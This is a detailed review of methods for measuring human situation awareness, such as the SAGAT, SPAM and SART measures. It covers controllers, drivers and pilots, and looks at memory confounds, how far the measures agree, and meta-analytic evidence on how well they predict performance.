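In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley tested for forgetting by comparing answers given soon after a freeze began with answers given minutes later. If people had been forgetting, the later answers should have been worse. Endsley found no decline, even five or six minutes into a freeze, and concluded that the limits of human memory did not affect SAGAT.

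Answers that last for five minutes are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. Working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, usually loses unrehearsed details within about half a minute, so these answers probably come from something more durable. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley describes attention and working memory as critical limits on awareness, which people can get around by using mental models, their long-term knowledge of how a system behaves. An experienced controller might remember six aircraft as one familiar pattern, such as a line of arrivals descending towards the same airport, and recall some of the details from the pattern.

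But the experiment can't rule out losses in the first few seconds. Suppose pilots know 80% of the answers when the screen goes blank, only 60% ten seconds later, and then forget nothing more. If the first answers come after ten seconds, the scores will stay at about 60% for the rest of the freeze and look like perfect retention. An experimenter could check by asking some people a single question the instant the display disappears, and asking others the same question two minutes later.

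Mental models can also make people look more aware than they were, because they help people reconstruct facts they never noticed. Aircraft flying east normally use different altitudes from those flying west, so a controller who remembers an aircraft's direction can rule out about half the possible altitudes. This inference is usually right, but it fails when a pilot has strayed to the wrong altitude, which is when the controller most needs to know. The queries can also remind people of things they weren't thinking about, so relying on memory can raise scores as well as lower them.

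### What experts leave on the screen

The experienced controllers in Endsley and Rodgers' study recalled some details poorly. They got only 28% of the speeds right. Of the aircraft they had put on the map, they knew the number in the call sign for 38% and whether the aircraft was turning for 35%. They did much better on the letters of the call sign, which usually identify the airline, getting roughly three quarters right.

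Many of the wrong answers may have been close. The average error was 22 knots for speed, with 10 allowed, and about 16 degrees for heading, with 15 allowed. A controller may have known that an aircraft was fairly fast and heading roughly north-east, and relied on the screen for the exact figures. Sensible guesses could also partly explain these averages, since airliners at similar altitudes tend to fly at similar speeds.

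Relying on the screen for a fact instead of remembering it can still lead to errors. Endsley and Rodgers link controllers' poor memory for call signs to the 4% of controllers' errors in which someone confused an aircraft's identity when reading back an instruction. A controller can look up a call sign in a second, but knowing where to look isn't enough if the wrong pilot answers, because the controller has to notice the mismatch while listening, perhaps while looking at another aircraft.

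The Atlanta controllers may also have remembered less because they were only watching. In *Situation awareness during driving* (1997), Gugerty found that people who controlled a simulated car remembered the positions of potentially hazardous cars better than passengers did. This fits with Endsley and Rodgers, who doubted that controllers discard such details when they are doing the job themselves.

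A comparison of expert and ordinary drivers better supports the idea that skilled people remember fewer details. *Expert Drivers and Situational Awareness* (2017) compared paramedics, who drive for a living, often in a hurry, with non-experts, controlling for memory, age and driving experience. The non-experts were better at reporting surface details, such as the presence of a blue car, while the paramedics were better at understanding the situation and predicting what might happen, such as a car pulling out in front of them. This difference is another reason not to add up scores across levels.

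In 2012, Dan Chiappe, Thomas Strybel and Kim-Phuong Vu proposed a situated theory of situation awareness, which holds that operators normally form partial pictures of the situation, update them constantly, and often remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Situation Awareness Probe Questions for Predicting Air-Traffic-Management Performance*, Miles, Vu and colleagues (2013) explain that, on this view, awareness exists in the interaction between the operator and the task environment, much as in Smith and Hancock's account.

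The theory predicts that people keep general and high-priority information in their heads and leave the rest on the display. Miles and colleagues describe a 2012 test by Morgan and others, who timed answers to questions asked while the displays stayed visible. People answered general questions faster than specific ones, as predicted, but they were no faster on high-priority information than on low-priority information. The first result could also have another explanation, because general questions may take less searching.

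### Recall and the knowledge drivers act on

People may also act on knowledge that they can't report. Leo Gugerty and William Tirre, in the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, give the example of someone who drives while deep in conversation and then remembers nothing of the last few minutes. They ran experiments to test whether drivers use much knowledge that they can't recall.

In the first experiment, 34 people watched animated scenes of highway traffic from the driver's seat, each lasting 18 to 35 seconds. They then marked where the other cars had been on a bird's-eye view of the road. In half of the sessions, they could also brake, accelerate or change lanes when another car was about to hit them. Gugerty and Tirre scored whether people reacted to the hazard at all, even if they chose the wrong response, and whether they avoided swerving into a car in their blind spot. Both scores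 were meant to reflect what people knew more than how well they drove.

People who recalled the cars more accurately were also better at detecting hazards (a correlation of .55) and avoiding cars in the blind spot (.47). Gugerty and Tirre concluded that recall and driving drew on the same knowledge, and that drivers could report it. Gugerty reached a similar conclusion in a 1997 study.

In Gugerty and Tirre's second experiment, with 46 people, both correlations were close to zero. They called the driving results "unexplainably discrepant," though they suggested that the driving scores had become less reliable because there were only half as many trials. But based on the reliabilities they published, this would have reduced the correlation for hazards only from .55 to about .51. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a gap this large between two groups of these sizes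 less than 1% of the time.

Another result shows that a recall score can fall without any loss that matters. As the number of cars rose from four to seven, the share that people recalled fell from about 95% to 80%, but their driving scores did not change. They remembered more cars in total, about 5.6 on average instead of 3.8. They remembered cars best when these were nearby, in front or approaching, so the cars they forgot were mostly ones they could safely forget.

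### Whether working memory predicts scores

If SAGAT mainly measures memory, people with more working memory should score higher on it. Gugerty and Tirre tested this too, by giving their participants many ability tests. The table shows how strongly working memory correlated with each score. In the first experiment, the working memory score also included general cognitive ability, because the two were hard to separate.

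| | Accuracy of recall | Detecting hazards | Avoiding cars in the blind spot | Avoiding crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (34 people) | .73 | .60 | .62 | .63 |
| Experiment 2 (46 people) | .46 | .05 | −.26 | .53 |
| Experiment 3 (88 people) | Not tested | .44 | .32 | .43 |

Keeping track of traffic takes memory. The simulator did not show cars directly alongside, for example, so people could know about a car in the blind spot only by remembering that it had gone in and not come out. Working memory also predicted how people drove, including in the third experiment, where nobody had to recall anything for the experimenter. A measure of awareness should therefore be related to memory, which makes the correlation of .73 weaker evidence than it looks that recall tests measure memory instead of awareness.

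Experiments that interfere with memory support this more directly. *Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness*, a thesis on driving, found that an extra task impaired people's recognition of hazards more when it occupied their visual and spatial memory than when it occupied their memory for speech. This suggests that drivers use visual and spatial memory to recognize hazards, not just to answer questions about them.

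The same table also weakens Gugerty and Tirre's argument that recall and driving draw on the same knowledge, because people with good working memory may have done well at both for that reason alone. The published figures for the first experiment make it possible to compare people of equal ability. This reduces recall's correlation with detecting hazards from .55 to about .20, and with avoiding cars in the blind spot from .47 to about .03. Its correlation with avoiding crashes falls less, from .69 to about .43. Recall therefore seems to have captured something useful about the situation besides general ability, although 34 people are too few to be sure.

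A better test of the objection is to see whether working memory matters more when the display is hidden. Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, in *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, describe a 2007 experiment by Gonzalez and Wimisberg in which people played a computer simulation over several days and answered queries with the display either covered or visible. Working memory predicted their scores only when the display was covered, and it mattered more for queries about perception than about projection.

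This is the best evidence that hiding the display adds a memory test, at least for surface details, and it comes from a chapter Endsley co-wrote. But the link between working memory and the scores weakened with practice, which fits Endsley's argument that experienced people rely less on working memory. A 2004 study of pilots, *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, found much the same. Spatial working memory best predicted awareness among novices, while skill in using long-term memory to keep track of the flight mattered more among experts.

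In 2013, Robert Gutzwiller and Benjamin Clegg found that working memory was related to projection, the level at which Gonzalez and Wimisberg had found it less important. Gutzwiller had noted in *Individual differences in working memory affect situation awareness* (2011) how little research there was on this question in novices. Inexperience may explain the difference between the two findings, because a novice has to work out step by step where things are going, which takes working memory, while someone who has played the same simulation for days may recognize what comes next.

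In the 2021 review, Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, and concluded that SAGAT does not rely too heavily on memory. This is plausible for experienced people, but small studies can easily miss such a link. Even if there is no link, the objection about facts on the display would largely remain. Controllers with excellent and poor memories alike may look up speeds on the screen when they need them, because they have no reason to memorize them. Both would then get the query wrong, and their scores would show no relationship with working memory.

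### Scoring where people look

In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2019) list reliance on memory as one of several problems with freeze probes. They propose measuring awareness by whether people look at the right things at the right time, which requires no recall.

In one experiment, people watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. From time to time, the screen went blank and they reported the state of the dials. The number of crossings they caught was more closely related to whether they had looked at a dial as its pointer crossed the threshold than to their answers while the screen was blank.

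The task suits their argument well because a constantly moving pointer is hardly worth remembering, and it is difficult to notice it crossing a line without looking at it. Controllers have more reason to remember things, such as an instruction they just gave a pilot to descend. Scoring where they look could also penalize good memory, because a controller who remembers an aircraft's altitude doesn't need to look at it again. And since people can look at something without noticing it, inferring awareness from where they look is uncertain too.

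### The same objection to SPAM

SPAM's visible displays create the opposite problem. Someone who reads quickly can answer a question correctly without having known anything about it beforehand.

A controller who has never noticed an aircraft might find its altitude in two seconds because the screen is tidy and they read quickly. A colleague who already knew the altitude might take three seconds because they check it before answering. SPAM would score the first controller as more aware because they answered faster. The situated view counts knowing where to look as part of awareness, but not general reading speed.

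The times that Miles and colleagues recorded show that whether a test measures memory or awareness can depend heavily on the question used. Their data came from students on a radar course, who answered a question on a touch screen every three minutes while controlling simulated traffic. A statistical analysis of data from 39 students sorted the questions into three groups.

| Questions about | Average time to a correct answer |
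|---|---|
| Possible conflicts, overall traffic and the next actions | 12 seconds |
| Distances and differences in altitude | 14 seconds |
| Aircraft entering the sector and earlier conflicts | 9 seconds |

Miles and colleagues take the slow answers about distances as a sign that students looked distances up but kept information relevant to their next actions in mind. But the fastest answers were about low-priority information, which people should have little reason to keep in mind. They explain this by the simplicity of those questions. Similarly, the distance questions could have taken longer because students had to find and compare the distances. The response times may therefore depend more on how hard the questions were than on where students kept the information.

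Gonzalez and Wimisberg's experiment raises a similar doubt about accuracy when the display is visible. Scores improved with practice when the display was covered, but not when it was visible. Several days of practice should improve awareness, so the visible display may have let beginners read off answers they would otherwise have had to learn.

An experimenter could estimate how much search speed contributes to response times by showing still pictures of the traffic to people who had not been controlling it and asking them the same questions. If these newcomers took 5 seconds to answer and the controllers took 4, following the traffic would have saved the controllers at most one second. The newcomers would need similar experience with the display, or they might be slower only because they didn't know where to look.

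### Which queries suffer most

The memory objection is strongest for exact values that are always on the screen and that people need only at moments they can foresee. A controller about to change an aircraft's speed knows that they need the current speed and where to find it. The objection is much weaker for knowledge that people need in order to know when to look. A controller can't decide to look up a conflict they don't suspect, even if both aircraft are on the screen.

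| Query in the Atlanta study | Correct | How much the objection matters |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 28% | A great deal, since one glance gives the answer |
| Number in the call sign | 38% | A great deal, except when the controller has to catch a mistake by ear |
| Which aircraft are present | 67% | Somewhat, since a glance helps only if the controller thinks to look there |
| Which aircraft have not finished carrying out an instruction | 23% | Less, since some instructions exist only as speech that the controller has to remember |
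| Which aircraft will conflict | 86% | Least, since the controller has to notice the problem before looking into it |

Controllers scored about equally low on unfinished instructions and on speed. The low score for unfinished instructions is more worrying, because a controller who loses track of an instruction may not notice that a pilot has failed to follow it.

The objection also applies in part to queries about the future. A controller may not yet have worked out whether two aircraft will conflict, but could do so in a moment with the screen in view. This is much harder once the freeze hides their positions. Endsley could fairly reply that the controller did not know at the time of the freeze whether the aircraft would conflict, which is what the query was meant to measure. Whether that counts as poor awareness depends on how soon the controller would have checked.

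Comparisons between displays need particular care, because a better display may give people less reason to memorize what it shows. If a new radar screen makes speeds easier to read, controllers may stop trying to remember them. Their SAGAT scores for speed could then fall even if they can always read the right speed when they need it. An experimenter who relied on that query would then choose the worse screen.

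## Whether the measures agree with one another

A controller who looks up speeds instead of memorizing them may do badly on SAGAT, do well on SPAM, and give themselves a high rating on SART. If many people get such mixed results, the choice of measure determines who appears well informed. Researchers check for this by giving the same people two measures and correlating the scores.

### What a correlation can prove

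Two measures can agree because a third factor, such as workload, affects both. Heavy workload can reduce awareness, as it did in the unmanned-vehicle study by Endsley and colleagues, and it should also lower SART scores directly, because the formula subtracts demand. Suppose SAGAT and SART each correlate at −.6 with workload and have nothing else in common. Their expected correlation with each other is then (−.6) × (−.6) = .36, even if SART contains no other information about what people know.

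Two good measures can also seem to disagree because their scores contain a lot of random error. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. It limits the correlation that a study can expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The attenuation formula estimates the observed correlation between two measures by multiplying their true correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation is .6 and the reliabilities are .5 and .7, the observed correlation will be about .6 × √.35, or .35. Even a perfect true correlation would be observed as only about .59. An observed correlation of about .35 might therefore come from two noisy measures of awareness that are fairly closely related, or from two measures that have only workload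 in common.

SAGAT scores may sometimes be this unreliable. Durso and colleagues (1999) asked each controller three SAGAT queries about the present and three about the future, and scores on the two sets correlated at .35. If both sets measure the same thing, the Spearman-Brown formula for combining two halves of a test gives the six-query score a reliability of (2 × .35) / (1 + .35), or about .52. This estimate is very rough because the study had only twelve controllers.

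Reliability figures for these measures are scarce, which makes it hard to correct an observed correlation for attenuation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. An analyst who assumes low enough reliabilities can make almost any positive correlation look strong. The formula is more useful for ruling out random error as the reason a correlation is negative. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't make a positive correlation negative, except by chance in a small sample.

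### Endsley's review of queries and self-ratings

In *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (2020), Endsley collected studies comparing SAGAT or SPAM with self-ratings. Moens and colleagues summarize the results, which also cover an observer scale and one SAGAT variant.

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SART | SAGAT and SPAM | Moderate correlations in some studies, no significant correlation in most |
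| CARS and MARS | SAGAT and SPAM | Inconsistent |
| LETSSA, a self-rating scale for tasks in which little happens | SAGAT | Positive in one study of simulated train driving |
| SABARS, on which experts rate what they see a person do | SAGAT | Positive in one infantry study with 14 people |
| QUASA | SAGAT and CARS | Positive with both in one study |

Unlike SART, CARS and MARS do not subtract demand from understanding. If SART disagreed with SAGAT only because of its formula, CARS and MARS should agree with SAGAT much better than SART does. Their results are mixed, which suggests that the disagreement comes at least partly from asking people to judge their own awareness.

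The lack of a significant correlation in most studies is weaker evidence that the measures disagree than it sounds. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be significant. If the attenuated correlation is .35, only about a third of studies of that size will find a significant one, so a count of the studies will suggest that the measures usually disagree. The significant correlations will average about .55, which makes the measures seem to agree quite well if the other results are ignored. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticize Endsley's separate review of SAGAT and SPAM for selecting results by significance in this way.

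Still, even small studies would usually detect a strong correlation. If the correlation between the scores were .6, about four in five studies of 20 people would find it significant. The results Endsley collected are therefore compatible with modest agreement between SART and the query methods, but an experimenter can't treat SART as an easy substitute for SAGAT.

### SAGAT and SART in the same experiment

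Few experiments have compared the methods directly. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues describe several earlier ones and report their own, published in 2009.

Endsley, Selcon, Hardiman and Croft tested fighter pilots in 1998 and found no correlation between SAGAT and SART. In 2000, Endsley, Sollenberger and Stein compared two air traffic control displays and found that controllers who did better on Level 1 SAGAT queries gave higher SART ratings overall and for supply of attention. But those who did better on Level 2 and Level 3 queries gave lower ratings for supply and for understanding.

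Effort could explain the negative correlation with supply, since controllers who were struggling to make sense of the traffic may have concentrated harder. It doesn't explain the correlation with understanding, the part of SART that should match Level 2 most closely. Some of these correlations may be due to chance, because comparing every SAGAT level with every part of SART requires many tests. If they are real, a total SAGAT score would have hidden them.

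For their own experiment, Salmon and colleagues recruited 20 students at Brunel University to act as military commanders. Each student used reports from simulated agents in the field to mark buildings, routes, hostile areas and events such as fires on a map of the campus. The experimenters froze the task at random points to ask SAGAT queries. Afterwards the students filled in SART and answered interview questions about their decisions and the information they had used. The researchers turned each interview into a network of linked ideas and used signal detection to score it against an expert's network.

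SAGAT scores ranged from 5 to 19 out of 24, so there were differences between students for the other methods to detect. None of the three methods correlated significantly with another. The researchers compared the total SAGAT score and the scores for each level with the total SART score and its three parts. The 16 correlations ranged from −.23 to .375, with nine positive and seven negative.

This lack of agreement is more surprising because the students rated themselves after answering the SAGAT queries. Those who had found the queries hard had a reason to lower their ratings, which should have pushed the two measures towards agreement.

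However, the sample was too small to show that the measures are unrelated. An observed correlation of .10 among 20 people is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −.36 to .52 in the wider population. That range includes the .35 expected from two noisy measures with a true correlation of .6. The Level 3 scores were especially unsuited to correlation because twelve students scored 0 and the other eight scored only 1. One lucky guess could therefore move a student from the bottom group to the top.

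### SAGAT and real-time probes

Researchers have compared SAGAT with real-time probes less often than with SART, but have found somewhat better agreement. In their 2000 experiment, Endsley, Sollenberger and Stein found a moderate correlation between SAGAT and real-time probes for Level 1. In the same year, Jones and Endsley reported a study of air defence teams in a simulator that used SAGAT, real-time probes, SART and the NASA Task Load Index. SAGAT correlated significantly with the real-time probes but not with SART, which was related to the workload ratings instead. In their 2004 paper, the correlation between SAGAT and real-time probes was also significant, but weak.

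All three awareness measures in the air defence study also distinguished the easier scenario from the harder one, even though SART did not correlate with the other two. This can happen because a correlation shows whether two measures rank people in the same order, while comparing averages shows whether they rank scenarios or displays in the same order. One person's 5 on a rating scale may be another's 6, which weakens correlations between people but matters less when each person rates both displays. Two methods that don't correlate may therefore still lead a designer to the same choice.

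SAGAT and SPAM would probably not agree perfectly even if both worked well. A careful controller who knows an altitude will do well on SAGAT but look slow on SPAM if they check it before answering. People can also postpone a SPAM question until a quieter moment, so the two methods may sample different parts of the same run.

If experimenters use the methods in separate runs, any correlation between them is also limited by how consistent people are from one run to the next. Durso and colleagues gave their controllers SAGAT, SPAM and SART in three different scenarios. They did not report correlations between the methods, and twelve people would have been too few to detect moderate ones.

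### Whether SART is the problem

Endsley argues that the measures diverge because self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. The air defence study fits this explanation well. SAGAT and SPAM, whose questions have correct answers, agreed with each other, while SART correlated with workload.

In one study reported by Moens and colleagues, SART correlated positively with QUASA confidence but negatively with QUASA accuracy. Both QUASA scores came from the same statements at the same moments, so differences in timing or subject matter can't explain why the correlations differed. Low reliability can't easily explain it either, because random error should have weakened a positive correlation with accuracy rather than reversed it.

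The positive correlations between QUASA and both SAGAT and CARS could still fit Endsley's explanation, because QUASA produces separate scores for accuracy and confidence. They would fit if the accuracy score correlated with SAGAT and the confidence score with CARS.

SART scores sometimes correlate with eye-tracking measures. One review in Moens and colleagues' collection found that three of five studies using SART, and four of ten using SAGAT or a variant, reported a significant correlation with at least one such measure. This is poor evidence that SART measures awareness, because eye movements also change with workload. A study that tried several measures could also find a correlation by luck. With five unrelated measures, the chance of at least one significant result is about 23%.

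Endsley's explanation has a more serious problem, because disagreement with SAGAT is evidence against SART only if SAGAT is accurate. Moens and colleagues point out that researchers often judge other tools against SAGAT or the three-level model behind it, even when those tools may measure something else. Endsley developed SAGAT and also wrote the reviews that supply most of the evidence for it. The 2009 experiment gives SAGAT some independent support, since a team with a rival theory ran it and still found that only SAGAT correlated with performance. That support is limited because the task and the queries both involved knowing what was where on the map.

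### Whether each method measures a different part of awareness

Salmon and colleagues shared some of these doubts about SART, but they mainly concluded that the methods measure different things. They had analysed the content of the questions before the experiment. The SAGAT queries were about particular things, such as platoons, routes and vulnerable locations. The SART items covered general features of the situation and the person, such as instability and alertness. The interview questions were in between, covering goals, decisions and the information behind them. They recommended using several compatible methods together in complex team tasks.

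This explanation fits SAGAT and SPAM well, because a controller needs to remember some facts and find others quickly. A weak positive correlation between the two measures is about what one would expect.

It is less convincing for SART. Someone's confidence may be worth knowing, but it is a judgement about their awareness, and counting it as part of awareness is largely a choice of definition. Taylor, who defined awareness more broadly than Endsley, would presumably count it. Even then, confidence should be sensibly related to the other parts of awareness. If people who understand the traffic better rate their understanding lower, as the 2000 display study suggests, their ratings are a misleading guide to how well they understand it.

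The explanation that the methods measure different parts of situation awareness is also too easy to apply afterwards, because it could be given for any two measures that fail to correlate. To make it testable, researchers would have to say in advance which part each method captures and what else its scores should predict.

### Whether there is a single thing to measure

If Sarter and Woods are right that situation awareness is only a label for several cognitive processes, the methods disagree because there is no single quantity for them to measure. The best evidence for this view is disagreement among scores from the same method, since differences between methods can't explain it.

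Situation awareness scores often agree poorly with one another. Durso and colleagues noted that the .35 correlation between present and future SAGAT queries could mean either that the test was unreliable or that the queries measured separate kinds of awareness. Their SPAM scores and Collier and Follesø's SACRI scores agreed similarly poorly. Durso's team found only one high correlation among the SART ratings, .88 between understanding and a direct rating of situation awareness. They took this to mean that controllers barely distinguished the two questions.

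Durso's team also planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly, in two other scenarios. They reasoned that if awareness is a single thing, a good measure of it should predict who catches the errors. None of SART, SAGAT or SPAM predicted how many errors controllers caught when working alone. Catching errors in that scenario also did not predict catching them in the other, where the controllers had an assistant (the correlation was −.18).

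These results fit the idea that awareness is specific to particular facts and moments. But they fit unreliable measurement almost as well, because each scenario had only four scored errors and the study had only twelve controllers. The positive correlations between SAGAT and real-time probes suggest that at least some knowledge can be detected however an experimenter asks about it.

A larger experiment could help to separate the three explanations, because they predict different patterns of results. Participants would answer both SAGAT and SPAM questions about several topics, such as altitudes and upcoming conflicts, and rate their own awareness of each. The experimenter would also measure workload and general confidence.

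| Explanation | SAGAT and SPAM on the same topic | Different topics within one method | Self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART and similar ratings are invalid | Agree | May or may not agree | Follow confidence or workload, whatever people know |
| Each method measures a different part of awareness | Agree weakly | Agree fairly well | Add something useful that the queries miss |
| There is no single thing to measure | Agree | Do not agree | Agree with the queries topic by topic, if people judge themselves accurately |

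Each explanation could be partly true, so the results might not match any row exactly. The experiment would also need enough questions on each topic. It would need about 60 people, three times as many as in the 2009 study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .35.

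## Whether the measures detect differences and predict performance

When SAGAT, SPAM and SART give conflicting results, comparing them can't show which is right. Researchers therefore also check whether each measure detects expected differences in awareness and whether its scores predict performance. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from Endsley's 2021 review, which covered 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and related methods.

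### How often the measures find an expected difference

For each measure, Endsley calculated the percentage of studies that found a difference in awareness where theory predicted one, such as between two displays or two levels of automation.

| Measure | Studies that found the expected difference |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure | 94% |
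| SPAM | 64% |
| Other real-time probes | 73% |
| SACRI, 4 studies | 75% |
| QUASA, 6 studies | 67% |
| SALSA, 2 studies | 100% |

The percentages behind SAGAT's apparently large lead over SPAM count statistically significant results, which depend on much more than the measure. As with harm from freezes, detection depends on sample size. A study of 12 people has only about a 35% chance of detecting a moderate improvement in awareness, compared with about 80% for a study of 34, so the same measure would look more than twice as sensitive in the larger studies.

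Studies with more comparisons are also more likely to count as successes. Bakdash and colleagues point out that Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its comparisons was significant. If the study of 12 people scored each of the three levels separately, and each score had an independent 35% chance of showing the improvement, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one did.

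Both problems affect the 94% figure in particular. The two SAGAT percentages imply that the 88 studies departing from the procedure found the expected difference about 80% of the time. Real freezes may explain some of the gap between 80% and 94%, but the procedure also requires separate scores and an adequate sample, which would have raised the figure even if the freezes had made no difference. Endsley's abstract compares the 94% with SPAM's 64%. If the SPAM figure covers every SPAM study, SAGAT's 85.5% is the fairer comparison.

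Selective publication can inflate the percentages further. If 70 out of 100 studies find the expected difference, and journals publish all of those but only half of the other 30, the success rate among published studies will be 82%. This would affect SAGAT and SPAM alike, so it is a better reason to doubt the absolute figures than the gap between them.

Someone also has to decide which differences theory predicts. A reviewer who knows that a new display made no difference to SAGAT scores can easily conclude that the display was no better than the old one and leave the study out. It is safest for people who haven't seen the results to decide which differences a measure should detect.

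Another problem is that the count includes only cases where awareness should have differed. A measure that showed a difference every time, whether or not there was one, would score 100%. Experimenters should therefore also test how often each measure shows a difference when there is none. They could, for example, compare two displays that differ only in the colour of the border.

### How Endsley's review selected correlations

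To find out how well the measures predict performance, Endsley scored each paper 1 if it reported at least one significant positive correlation between awareness and performance, 0.5 if its best result was only marginally significant, and 0 otherwise. Endsley also averaged the correlations for each measure, but included only the significant and marginally significant ones because "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures".

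That is true. Knowing the altitudes of aircraft should help a controller keep them apart, but it may do little to reduce delays. But Endsley used the results to decide which correlations were relevant. If knowledge of altitudes had failed to predict collisions, which it clearly should predict, she would have left that correlation out of the average too.

Suppose a study of 24 people, the median size in this literature, reports correlations of .45, .20 and .05 with three measures of performance. Only the first is significant, so the study contributes .45 to the average, although its three correlations average .23. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about .27 to be even marginally significant on Endsley's one-tailed test, so the average of the selected correlations can't be low, however weak the real relationship is.

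Bakdash and colleagues reexamined 38 of the 46 papers that Endsley had scored for prediction and collected all 241 correlations reported in detail. Endsley's rule excluded 124 of them. The average correlation was .46 with the rule and .29 without it, and about 92% of the 241 correlations were below .46.

They also calculated how likely a paper was to earn full marks. If the true correlation is .29 and 24 people take part, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant. With three tests, the usual number per paper, the chance of at least one significant result rises to 79%. This calculation treats the tests as independent, so the chance would be somewhat lower for three similar measures of performance. Even so, a paper's score depends heavily on how many correlations its researchers tested.

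The .29 may be too high. In 14 papers, Bakdash and colleagues found 139 correlations that researchers had evidently calculated but left out or described only as not significant. Ten papers had also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One of these had 10 participants but tested a correlation of .32 as though there were 54, which made the correlation significant when it would have been far from significant with 10.

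### A modest link with a wide spread

The 2020 critique used Endsley's list of papers, so it could not show what a fresh search would find. For a meta-analysis, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) searched the literature systematically and collected 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was .26, and no measure averaged much above the middle of the range that psychologists usually consider medium.

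A correlation of .26 means awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Someone with an above-average awareness score would have about a 58% chance of performing above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With Endsley's average of .46, the chance would be about 65%.

The correlations varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular study. Their plausible range was −.15 to .60. If that range covers 95% of correlations and their distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about one in ten would be negative, meaning that people with higher awareness scores performed slightly worse. The earlier critique found a similar spread, with real differences between results from the same paper as well as between papers, so differences between jobs or simulators can't explain all of the variation.

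*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Ergonomics, 2026) is broadly consistent with this. It combines 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and reports a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. Only some of the 265 effects concern performance, because the analysis also covers seven factors that might influence awareness. Of these factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness.

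As with correlations between the measures, random error could make the observed relationship weaker than the true one. With reliabilities of .5 and .7, a true correlation of .44 would show up as about .26. But including unreported results would probably lower the average correlation. Nobody knows the reliabilities or the missing results well enough to say which correction should be larger.

The 2021 meta-analysis concludes that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. This is a fair warning to designers who test a display only with SAGAT and assume that people will do the job better with it. But a small average improvement can matter a great deal when the aim is to prevent rare failures. Suppose the whole correlation of .26 reflects awareness improving performance, and a new display raises awareness by one standard deviation. Average performance would then rise by about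 a quarter of a standard deviation. If performance follows a bell curve, runs as bad as the current worst 1% would become about half as common.

### Whether SAGAT predicts better than SPAM

The abstract of Endsley's review describes SAGAT and SPAM as equally predictive of performance. Moens and colleagues rely on that review but write in their discussion that SAGAT is more predictive than real-time probes such as SPAM.

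The averages in Endsley's review were .459 for SAGAT and .411 for SPAM, with overlapping confidence intervals, so they give little reason to prefer SAGAT. Both averages also come from the selected correlations. When Bakdash and colleagues included all the correlations, SPAM's average changed less than SAGAT's, which makes an advantage for SAGAT look even less likely. Endsley's abstract is the better guide here. Questions asked only at the end of a trial had the highest average, .533, though Endsley advises against using them in place of freezes. They may predict performance better, or their average may be higher because the studies that used them were smaller, and a correlation has to be larger to be statistically significant in a small study.

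SPAM predicted performance better than offline questions in one direct comparison. *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* (2006) reports an experiment with a simplified air traffic control test that the US Federal Aviation Administration used to select controllers. The researchers first predicted three measures of performance from tests of intelligence, memory, personality and other characteristics, and then added awareness scores. SPAM scores improved the predictions. Answers to the same questions asked offline added nothing for two of the measures and only 2% for the third.

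This is a demanding test because it counts only what a measure predicts beyond intelligence and memory tests. But it doesn't prove that SPAM measured awareness better, because SPAM could predict performance partly by reflecting workload.

In the 2008 experiment in which live questions slowed novices down, the researchers took account of workload ratings before testing whether awareness scores predicted performance. Slower SPAM answers still went with more collisions and more violations of the airspace rules. SPAM answer times accounted for 37% of the variation in violations, while SAGAT-style questions at the end of the run accounted for 12%, which was only marginally significant. With 21 participants, the difference between the two methods could easily have been due to chance.

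In the same experiment, whether the measures predicted performance depended on how performance was defined. SART, SAGAT and SPAM all had some success in predicting safety, but none predicted how long aircraft waited to enter the sector or how long they were delayed inside it. A rule that gives a measure full credit for one significant correlation would not count either failure.

### Attention to the present and the future

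Durso and colleagues' 1999 study of twelve air traffic control instructors suggests that some kinds of awareness may even be associated with worse performance. To measure performance, an expert watched each controller and counted how many of 27 aspects of the work were unsatisfactory or needed improvement. The expert also counted the control actions still needed at the end of the scenario to get every aircraft safely out of the sector. Fewer remaining actions meant that the controller had moved traffic more efficiently.

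The researchers then used stepwise regression, which adds predictors to a statistical model one at a time and keeps those that pass a set threshold. The possible predictors included workload ratings as well as awareness scores, so where a workload rating entered the model, the percentages below are for the two combined.

| Measure | What went with a better expert evaluation | What went with fewer remaining actions |
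|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | More right answers about the future (14% of the variation) | More right answers about the future and fewer about the present, with a workload rating (74%) |
| SPAM | More right answers about the present, with a workload rating (53%) | Faster answers about the future (about 13%) |
| SART | Higher ratings for supply of attention, with a workload rating (35%) | Lower ratings for demand and for understanding (27%) |

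Four controllers did well on SAGAT questions about the present but badly on those about the future, and they left an average of 24 actions undone. Two controllers with the opposite pattern left an average of 8. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers can become so absorbed in the present traffic that they neglect what is coming. They explain the SART result in the same way, assuming that controllers took "understanding" to mean understanding of the present situation.

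This hypothesis is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers counted two or three right answers out of three as a good score, so someone who guessed every time would have a 50% chance of a good score. If all twelve controllers had guessed every answer, about three would have looked focused on the present and three on the future, compared with the four and two the researchers found.

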